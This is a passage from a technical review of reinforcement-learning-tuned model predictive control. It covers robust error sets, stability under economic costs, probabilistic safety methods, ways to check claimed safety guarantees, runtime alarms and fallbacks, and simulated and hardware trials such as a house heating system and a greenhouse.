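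In the one-step example, the model with θ = 0.08 has errors between −0.18 and 0.02. A robust planner must keep x + u + 0.08 + 0.02 at or below 1, so x + u can be at most 0.9. Any other θ with the correct error interval gives the same limit, so the learner can no longer gain reward by accepting violations. The expected cost is −0.900, compared with −0.910 for the unconstrained optimum at ρ = 10. Avoiding all violations therefore raises the expected cost by only 0.01 per step here, provided that the recorded errors include the extremes.

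Zanon and Gros apply this idea to tube-based MPC. They also let the learner choose the shape of the error set, since the smallest set that fits the data is not necessarily the best one for the task. An accurate boundary matters most in the directions that push the system towards an active constraint.

The simulated test system had a position, a velocity and an octagonal set of disturbances. The controller's error set could have only four sides, so it had to include some errors that never occur. The exact convex hull of the recorded errors had 28 sides. When the target moved to the upper position limit, Q-learning tightened the set in the corner that mattered there, which reduced the margin at the limit by about 0.019 on a permitted range from −1 to 1. Letting Q-learning also adjust the feedback gain K enlarged the terminal set and improved performance further.

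The wrong-model theorem still holds for this kind of controller, but only at states where the robust problem has a solution and only for policies that satisfy its tightened constraints. If the error set is too large, reward tuning can't recover the lost performance by changing the cost function.

In these tests, Zanon and Gros kept the model's matrices fixed so that the stored errors stayed valid. They suggest, but did not test, using a fixed linear model to enforce safety and one or more tunable, possibly nonlinear models to predict cost. This resembles the learning-based MPC of Dogan and colleagues, except that the cost models would be tuned for reward. In the one-step example, the safety model would enforce x + u ≤ 0.9, and no value of θ in the cost models could cause a violation.

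### Economic costs and stability

A valid error set keeps the system within its constraints but doesn't make it settle. Stability is especially uncertain if the learner minimises an economic cost, such as energy use minus the value of the product. Such a cost need not be lowest at the target, so V_N may not be a Lyapunov function.

In the running example without disturbance, a stage cost of u² − 0.02x² rewards deviations from the target through its second term. But holding the state at x requires u = −0.2x, which adds 0.04x² to the stage cost. This exceeds the reward of 0.02x², so the steady state with the lowest cost is still zero.

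To prove stability, the designer can add λ(x) − λ(f(x, u)) to the stage cost and λ to the terminal cost, for some function λ. Over the whole plan, everything cancels except λ(x_0), which the actions can't affect, so the optimal plan stays the same. With λ(x) = −0.2x², the new stage cost is

1.2u² + 0.48xu + 0.068x²,

which is at least 0.02x² for every action. The usual Lyapunov proof then works for the new cost, given suitable terminal conditions.

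A system and its cost are strictly dissipative if some λ makes the stage cost, minus its value at the best resting point, at least as large as a growing function of the distance from that point. In the example, such a λ exists as long as the reward for deviations is below 0.04x². Above that, holding the state away from zero lowers the cost. Strict dissipativity guarantees stability if λ is bounded and the constraint set is compact. Gros and Zanon cite a result that it is also necessary if the system is sufficiently controllable and the best resting point lies inside the constraints.

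For learning, they reverse the argument. The MPC's stage cost must always grow with the distance from the target, and the learner can freely adjust an extra term λ_θ(x_0). The term doesn't affect the actions, but it lets V_θ match the values of an economic cost that is sometimes negative. Zanon and colleagues enforce this condition on the stage cost at each update by requiring the quadratic stage and terminal costs to be positive definite. Without this requirement, learning might produce an MPC problem with no minimum, even if the initial cost was well chosen.

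This guarantees stability only for the model. It rules out the optimal policy in the doubling example, u = −0.5x, because that policy makes the model diverge, and a positive stage cost with the standard terminal conditions can't produce a policy that does. A wrong model can also make an unstable controller look stable, as with the underestimated actuator that caused a persistent oscillation. For the guarantee to cover the real system, V_θ must decrease for every error in the error set, which is the stability condition for updates in the previous section. Gros's robust controller therefore minimises the worst-case cost over the error set.

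### Discounting and random disturbances

A low γ can make the optimal policy itself unstable, so even perfect learning doesn't guarantee stability. In the running example without disturbance or constraints, the optimal policy for the stage cost x² + 10u² and γ = 0.5 lets deviations grow by 5.6% per step.

The designer could use γ = 1 inside the MPC and a lower γ for learning. Zanon and Gros consider this but say it is unclear how the mismatch between the two values affects the learned policy. In the example above, the optimal policy is unstable, so a learner restricted to stabilising controllers can't reach it. Zanon and Gros expect policy gradient methods to find the best policy that the restricted controller can represent. For a plant that must settle, that policy is better than the unstable one, even though its discounted cost is higher.

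Using γ = 1 throughout creates a different problem for random systems. In the running example with uniform disturbances and the stage cost x² + u², even the best controller has an average cost of about 0.0065 per step. The undiscounted total therefore grows without bound, and V* does not exist in its usual form. A definition based on average cost or on distributions of states could avoid this, but the deterministic stability proof doesn't carry over automatically. Gros and Zanon wrote in 2020 that dissipativity theory for stochastic economic MPC was not yet mature. They expected their cost modification to extend to it, but did not prove this.

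### Tests on a simulated evaporator

Gros and Zanon, and later Zanon and colleagues, tested reward tuning on an evaporator that concentrates a liquid. The controller sets the steam pressure and the flow of cooling water. The product's concentration must be at least 25% for quality reasons. Higher concentrations cost more, so if nothing fluctuated, operating exactly at the limit would be cheapest. The model assumes constant feed conditions and temperatures, but they vary randomly in the simulated plant.

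In the Gros and Zanon test, the MPC started from a careful economic tuning for the undisturbed model. Q-learning raised the average concentration, which avoided some constraint violations and lowered the cost by about 7%. When the simulated plant matched the model exactly, learning left the parameters almost unchanged, as expected if the initial tuning was already optimal. When learning started from a naive tuning, however, the parameters had not converged after 100,000 samples.

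Zanon and colleagues used a modified algorithm that solves a full fitting problem at each update instead of taking one gradient step. It converged from a naive tuning, and the resulting cost was about 14% lower than with that tuning and 12% lower than with the economic tuning. The standard algorithm did not converge with the same step size. The two studies used different penalties and learning settings, so their cost reductions are not directly comparable.

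In both studies, the state constraints were soft. Zanon and colleagues report that the tuned controller still violates the quality limit, rarely and slightly, because a higher concentration would cost more than the remaining penalties. This may be acceptable for product quality, but the same method would also allow such violations if the limit protected against an explosion.

The robust version by Zanon and Gros used a linear model and bounded fluctuations. Over 10,000 samples, the learner adjusted the cost gradient, the error set and the feedback gain. The error set grew overall but followed the recorded errors more closely in one corner. This change and the new gain moved the terminal set closer to the lowest-cost operating point. Zanon and Gros report these sets but no percentage saving, so the result doesn't show how much of the economic gain remains once the controller plans for every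 error in the set. The controller also used γ = 0.99, for which the standard stability proof does not hold.

### Learning which parameters are safe

The constrained updates above need a model with an error set, which is hard to build for strongly nonlinear systems. Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2022), in *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes*, instead learn directly which values of θ are safe. After each episode, they record θ and the largest violation z of each constraint. A Gaussian process then predicts z for other values of θ, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An update is allowed only if

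μ(θ) + q·σ(θ) ≤ 0,

where q is 1.28 for a required safety probability of 90%.

Airaldi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had to reach a destination in wind without leaving its permitted region. All eight physical parameters of the model were initially wrong by about 20%. The learner could adjust only two of them, the gravitational constant and the vertical thrust coefficient, plus a safety margin for the constraints. Over 50 episodes, the method reduced the number of unsafe episodes by 57% when it started without data and by 64% when it started with five earlier data points. The final cost was about 20% higher than with an exact model, although the learner had corrected only part of the model. They note that reward tuning can also be combined with identification, and cite a 2020 method by Martinsen and co-authors that does this.

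The reduction is relative to a learner with no safety mechanism, and many episodes were still unsafe. The method can predict violations only after observing some, or at least some near misses. If no update meets the required probability, the algorithm lowers that probability until one does. This happened mostly at the start, when the version without data had little basis for its predictions. For values of θ far from all data, where the predicted mean is zero, an update passes the test only once the required probability has dropped to 50%. The algorithm could instead reject the update and keep the last safe θ, but learning might then stop.

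The method also assumes that θ alone determines whether an episode is safe. A drone that starts from a different position or flies in different wind may violate its constraints with a θ that was safe before. The method therefore suits repeated tasks better than continuous operation under changing conditions.

### Tuning a barrier instead of the model

Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2025), in *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning*, keep the model fixed and add a control barrier function, a function h that is non-negative exactly where the state is permitted. In its simplest form, their constraint is

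h(x+) ≥ (1 − c)h(x),

so the state may use up at most a fraction c of its remaining distance to the limit in one step. For the upper limit in the running example, h(x) = 1 − x. At x = 0.8 with c = 0.7, the next state can be at most 0.94, which requires u ≤ −0.12 to allow for the worst disturbance. With c = 0.2, it can be at most 0.84, and the controller must apply u ≤ −0.22. A smaller c makes the controller brake earlier.

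Reinforcement learning adjusts c and a neural-network terminal cost. The value of c stays between 0 and 1, so the constraint never permits a predicted state outside the limits. Because the disturbances are random and may be unbounded, the controller checks the constraint on a sample of them and guarantees safety only with a chosen probability.

In a simulation with two states, the learned controller planned one step ahead and violated a constraint about 0.09% of the time during training. After training, its cost was similar to that of a controller without learning that planned 12 steps ahead, and it needed nearly 100 times less computing time. Both controllers had violation rates of about 0.1% or less. This suggests that reward tuning can replace a long horizon without causing many more violations.

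The test provides little evidence about learned models, because the method assumes that the dynamics are known and that disturbances can be sampled. The safety theorem also assumes that the optimisation always has a solution, which the experiment ensured by softening the constraints. The controller used only 32 disturbance samples, whereas the paper's formula requires about 3,170 to guarantee, with 99% confidence, at most a 5% chance of a violation within 12 steps. Airaldi and colleagues say that the formula is conservative and that they chose the number of samples for good practical results.

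### Planners with a learned internal state

Latent-model planners rely least on physical predictions. They convert observations such as camera images into a learned internal state and plan with a model of how that state changes. MuZero trains its model to predict rewards, values and its own policy, while TD-MPC2 also trains its model to predict the next internal state. Neither model has to reconstruct the observation, so both can ignore details that don't affect the reward.

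This addresses objective mismatch effectively, but it removes the quantities the safety proofs depend on. The internal state has no coordinate for a temperature or a distance unless the designer trains the model to provide one. A small error in the internal state may correspond to a large physical error, and each update of the encoder changes what every recorded internal state means. In their standard form, these planners also have no terminal set or hard state constraints. They always return an action, even from a state where a robust MPC would find no safe plan.

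The wrong-model theorem does not fill this gap because it requires the MPC's state to match that of the real system. Gros calls this a strong assumption, though one that can be relaxed. A model whose internal state omits a slowly rising temperature might predict rewards well for hours without showing that the temperature is nearing its limit. A designer can still use a planner with such a model to propose actions and pass them through a predictive safety filter, but the filter needs a physical state, a model of that state and an error set that is valid for the actions the planner proposes.

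## Checking a claimed guarantee

When a learned-model controller is claimed to be "safe with 99% probability", the probability may apply to one time step, a whole run or the draw of the training data. A reviewer should therefore write the claim out in full, then examine its assumptions, and look at the test results last.

### Writing out the claim

The reviewer can work through these questions in order:

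1. Which constraints does the claim cover, and does the optimiser treat them as hard? Many controllers only penalise violations of state limits. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025), for example, gives one of its safety constraints a large penalty weight "to mimic a hard constraint".
2. From which starting states does it hold? A tube-based controller with a short horizon accepts fewer states than one with a long horizon.
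3. For how long does it hold? Recursive feasibility covers all future steps, while some proofs cover only the next one.
4. With what probability does it hold, and over what randomness?
5. Which prediction errors does it allow, and does it cover one fixed θ or every update?
6. How accurately must the controller know the state?
7. Does it assume that the solver always finishes in time?

The full claim for the running example's two-step tube-based controller with K = 0.7 is that it keeps |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.3 forever from any starting state with |x| ≤ 0.603, provided that b = 1, |w| ≤ 0.1, the controller measures the state exactly, and the solver finishes at every step. Most published claims can be written in this form, and doing so often reveals a missing condition.

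The fourth question causes the most confusion. Suppose a Gaussian-process error bound holds with 99.9% probability over the noise in the training data, and a company installs the resulting controller in 1,000 identical machines. There is a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong for all 1,000 at once, and restarting them doesn't help. If the 99.9% instead refers to disturbances that affect each machine independently, we should expect about one machine to fail. Gros and Zanon use a third meaning, defining safety as the probability, given all data and prior knowledge, that the state satisfies its constraints at all times. This is a degree of belief, so two engineers with different prior knowledge can reach different values for the same controller.

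### Which assumptions can be tested

| Assumption | What a test can show | What the designer must argue |
|---|---|---|
| Every error lies in W | One error outside W disproves it | Why larger errors cannot occur |
| The dynamics are no steeper or rougher than assumed | Data can show that the assumed limit is too low | Why the limit holds between and beyond the data |
| The terminal set is invariant under the model | An exact computation can settle it for linear models and polytopes | Nothing more |
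| The state measurement is accurate enough | Comparison with a better instrument reveals typical errors | Why faults and delays stay within the allowance |
| The solver finishes in time | Timing on the final hardware reveals typical delays | Why no state takes longer, or why a late solution does no harm |
| The plant stays the same | Repeated tests can detect past drift | How fast it can change between tests |

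Papers often mention the measurement and solver assumptions only in passing, although violating either can push the state past a limit even when the model is perfect. If the running example is at x = 1 but the sensor reads 0.98, the controller then allows any action up to −0.276, and the worst disturbance takes the state to 1.024. A designer can account for this by adding the measurement error to the disturbance. With readings accurate to 0.02, the next reading can differ from its prediction by up to 0.1 + 0.02 + 1.2 × 0.02 = 0.144, which lowers the bound on the measured state from 1.0 to 0.78. This is cautious, since full braking near the limit doesn't need an accurate reading, but the standard proof still applies.

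A late solution can make the system unsafe. At x = 0.75, the action u = 0 is safe because the next state is at most 1.0. If the solver then misses its deadline and the actuator holds u = 0 for another step, the state can reach 1.3.

Simulations often hide this problem because the simulated system is paused until the solver finishes. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), an exact MPC stayed within its limits in simulation but consistently took longer than the tool's 1-millisecond control cycle. A neural network trained to approximate the MPC was fast enough. The simulation results for the exact MPC therefore apply to a controller that the tool could not run, and the safety of the approximation must be shown separately.

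### From steps to runs

With a violation probability of 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent steps is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

To keep the probability at 1% for the whole run, each step may contribute only about 0.001%.

Failures at different steps are rarely independent, because a wrong parameter affects every step. Without independence, a 0.1% failure probability per step in a 1,000-step run is compatible with any per-run probability from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if the same few runs fail at every step, and 100% if each run fails exactly once. A reviewer who cares about whole runs therefore needs a per-run figure from the paper, because the per-step figure can't be reliably converted into one.

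Tests can bound the violation rate directly. Suppose 300 independent runs end without a violation. If the true rate were 1% per run, this would happen with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the test supports a bound of about 1% per run at 95% confidence. For n clean runs the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 runs. If one run fails, the engineer needs 473 runs in total to support the 1% bound.

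The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. In the running example with a true b of 0.8 and full braking from x = 0.9, uniform disturbances between −0.1 and 0.1 push the state past its limit within three steps in only 0.11% of runs, so 300 three-step runs would miss the problem 71% of the time. A test with w = 0.1 at every step reveals it in the first run. Testing should therefore include a search for the worst case as well as random runs. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* does this to a limited extent by deliberately placing the robot's target near a joint limit.

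The bound also requires the controller to stay the same throughout the test. An engineer who corrects a fault after run 200 has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different controller. Testing several controllers also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If ten candidates each have a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of them passes the 300-run test is about 40%.

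If a controller keeps learning, each trial has to be a complete learning run that starts from the initial data. Papers often report three such runs. Even if all three succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

### Proofs, simulations and hardware trials

A proof covers infinitely many runs of unlimited length, including disturbance sequences that no test would produce. But Reiter and colleagues point out that MPC's constraint guarantee applies to a particular model of the environment. A proof also doesn't cover programming errors or hardware faults such as a loose cable.

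Simulations can test the actual control software over many runs. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) reports 500,000 trajectories of a learned approximation to an MPC, all of which converged without a violation. This supports an upper bound of about six violations per million trajectories under the tested conditions. The paper presents the result as a sign that its theoretical guarantee is conservative. However, one trajectory came within 1.54 × 10⁻⁵ of a state limit, so a plant slightly different from the tested one could have violated that limit.

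Gros and Zanon suggest allowing for such differences by simulating a pessimistic model, whose predicted set covers every possible next state of the real system. They state that the estimated safety then converges to a lower bound on the true safety. This needs a further condition, because their definition specifies only which next states are possible, not how likely they are. In the example with b = 0.8, a simulation with uniform disturbances gives 99.9% safety over three steps, but a real system with a constant disturbance of 0.1 stays within the simulated range and fails every time. The designer must therefore also argue that the simulated disturbances are at least as harmful as the real ones.

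Hardware trials include unmodelled friction, delays and sensor faults, but few laboratories can run thousands of them, and nobody wants to provoke the worst case on an expensive machine. At present, the controllers with the strongest proofs are often not the ones tested on hardware. For example, Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, prove recursive feasibility, constraint satisfaction and convergence with high probability, and demonstrate their controller on a simulated planar quadrotor.

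### Checks during operation

Some assumptions can only be checked while the system runs. The controller already computes most of the quantities it needs for this.

| Check | Alarm | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The error lies outside W | Verify the command and the sensor, then enlarge W |
| Softened constraints | A slack variable is nonzero | Stop exploring and prepare the fallback |
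| Solver | It is late or finds no solution | Continue the previous plan with the tube's correction |
| Distance to the edge of the safe set | The distance is below a chosen reserve | Allow only actions that lead inwards |
| Lyapunov function | V_N falls by less than the proof requires | Suspend updates and check the latest one |

Any alarm should also suspend learning until an engineer or an automatic test has found the cause. An error outside W can come from a lost command or a faulty sensor even when the model is right. If a braking command of −0.3 never reaches the actuator, the apparent error in the running example jumps by 0.3, and a learner that fits this error will underestimate the braking strength. If the command and the sensor were fine, the controller must enlarge W, and the fallback takes over if the robust problem then has no solution.

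A single error outside a hard bound is enough to justify an alarm. But a set that should contain 99% of errors will miss about ten in 1,000 steps even if the claim is correct, so an alarm for each miss would be useless. Twenty or more misses in 1,000 steps would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time if the steps were independent.

The controller needs a margin from the edge of the safe set to allow for measurement errors and errors in the set itself. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* represents the safe set with a neural network and compares safety factors of 2%, 10% and 15%.

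Disturbances can raise the Lyapunov function V_N near the target, so the alarm should go off only if V_N(x+) exceeds V_N(x) − ℓ(x, u_0) plus the largest increase that errors in W can cause. Both values of V_N must use the same θ, or every update to θ could trigger a false alarm.

Too strict a threshold can make a controller almost useless. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) uses a filter that accepts a learned policy's proposal only if it passes a cost-decrease test, and otherwise continues with the previous plan. Over 300 test episodes, the controller applied only 4.4% of proposals on a robot arm and 35.7% on a vehicle under the strict test. Adding a tolerance that depends on the stage cost raised these rates to 97.1% and 98.3% and preserved the convergence proof. A constant tolerance can accept about as many proposals, but the proof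 doesn't cover it.

The learned policies violated constraints in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes without the filter, and in none with the filter under nominal conditions. For policies at the lower end of that range, this is weak evidence that the filter helped, because a policy with a violation rate of 0.6% has a 16% chance of completing 300 episodes without a violation.

### A tested fallback controller

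If the solver fails while all errors remain inside W, the controller can follow the previous plan with the tube's correction and then switch to the terminal control law. This takes little computation. In the study of the learned policies, shifting the old plan took 0.08 to 0.13 milliseconds, whereas solving the full problem for the arm took 5.7 to 39 milliseconds, depending on the horizon.

If an error falls outside W, the controller needs a fallback that does not rely on the old plan. In the running example, the rule u = −0.7x, limited to ±0.3, keeps the state in the safe set from any starting point inside it, whether b is 1 or 0.8, and needs no solver or estimate of b. Few real systems have such a simple rule, but an emergency brake, a shutdown sequence or the plant's old controller may keep the system safe over a smaller range of states. The reviewer should ask what that range is and what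 brings the system into it.

Normal operation hardly tests the fallback. If the solver fails once in a million steps, a 300-run trial may never use the fallback. Engineers therefore have to provoke failures by stopping the solver, freezing a sensor or dropping commands, especially near the edge of the safe set. The test should include the switch to the fallback, because *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* warns that a change of control law can cause a transient shock. It should also include the return to normal control, which is safe only if the MPC problem has a solution at the current state.

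### Trials on real systems

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested two heating controllers for one month each in an occupied house in Indiana. One was an MPC with a fixed model fitted in advance. The other also solved an MPC problem, but learned its model and cost function, first by imitating the existing controller and then through daily updates. Both planned 24 hours ahead in one-hour steps, which left plenty of time for computation. Compared with a constant setpoint, the learning controller saved an estimated 20.9% of heating energy and the fixed one 18.1%, but the margins of error were wide and part of the saving came from keeping the house cooler.

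The learning controller had no proof of safety. Its optimisation limited the heating power but only penalised deviations from the desired temperature. A separate rule prohibited setpoints below 17 °C, but the air temperature could still fall below that if the thermostat or heat pump failed. The occupants reported discomfort three times. In two of those cases, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had requested for that hour, so satisfying every constraint would not have prevented those two complaints.

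The measurement and actuation assumptions also failed in the trial. The controller measured the air temperature in the return duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. The controller planned heating power but could send only temperature setpoints, rounded to half a degree, so the power actually used sometimes differed a lot from the plan. The learner treated the resulting data as if the planned power had been delivered. One parameter drifted to a negative value, which implied that sunlight cools the house. Mulayim and colleagues argue that the model's physical structure still prevented erratic behaviour.

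Communication and sensor failures interrupted the controller five times, for about seven days in total. A lost command can also corrupt the learning data if the log records it as executed. Mulayim and colleagues therefore recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using a transition for learning.

A quadrotor needs much faster decisions. *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (Farger, Hall and Schoellig, 2026) uses a change of coordinates that makes the quadrotor's dynamics exactly linear. Gaussian processes learn the nonlinear relationship between the real inputs and those of the linear system. A linear MPC plans the motion, and a safety filter then chooses real inputs that respect the limits and lower a Lyapunov function with high probability. Both optimisation problems are convex, and in simulation the method needed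 several times less computation than a standard Gaussian-process MPC. In hardware experiments, it tracked its path competitively, and Farger and colleagues report that it remained feasible and within its constraints.

The proof guarantees the constraints and the Lyapunov decrease only for the next step, and only if the filter finds a solution, which is much less than these flights might suggest. Farger and colleagues state that they have no proof of recursive feasibility. They also assume a known bound on the RKHS norm and bounded measurement noise, and they expect constraint tightening to cover the error from treating continuous motion as discrete steps.

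*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports a trial in which the learned part is a safety function rather than the dynamics. A robot arm with seven joints had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It carried a 7.5 kg payload, although the safety function was trained for 6.8 kg. The solver could use at most 0.04 seconds of each 0.05-second step. The method was safe in 80% of runs, compared with 30% for a standard MPC and 40% for a safety filter. The other 20% were unsafe even though the experimenters had slowed the arm down to protect people and equipment. A reviewer would want to know how often the solver reached its time limit and what the arm did then.

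### A greenhouse in simulation

*Model-based reinforcement learning for predictive control and optimisation* (Airaldi, 2026) applies reward tuning to a lettuce greenhouse. The study is entirely simulated and leaves real-world tests to future work. The controller sets CO2 injection, ventilation and heating every 15 minutes and plans six hours ahead. It must keep CO2, temperature and humidity within limits over a 40-day growth cycle. All 28 model parameters start with errors of up to 20%. After each cycle, Q-learning adjusts these parameters and the weights of the cost, changing each by at most 5%.

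In the first cycle, the humidity was above its limit almost all the time. After 100 cycles, it exceeded the limit only a few times, and briefly. In a further 100 cycles with learning switched off, the tuned controller performed almost as well as an MPC that knew the true parameters, and it had fewer violations than the robust controllers in the comparison. It took 0.043 seconds per decision, compared with 1.23 seconds for a robust MPC that planned for 20 versions of the model.

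The study doesn't claim a safety guarantee, and the procedure above shows how much a guarantee would require. The constraints are soft, and the controller receives a perfect measurement of the state, including the dry weight of the growing lettuce. The simulated greenhouse uses the same equations as the controller's model with different parameter values, so the tests don't cover effects that the equations omit. All the weather profiles are variations of a single 40-day record from the Netherlands.

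The simulator is also unreliable outside the limits. The controllers with the most violations produced very large crops, and Airaldi attributes this to unrealistic growth in the model at dangerously high CO2 and humidity. Their profits therefore can't be compared with those of controllers that stayed within the limits. Running 100 growth cycles in a single real greenhouse would take about eleven years, so a grower would have to do most of the tuning in simulation and then test the result as a fixed controller.
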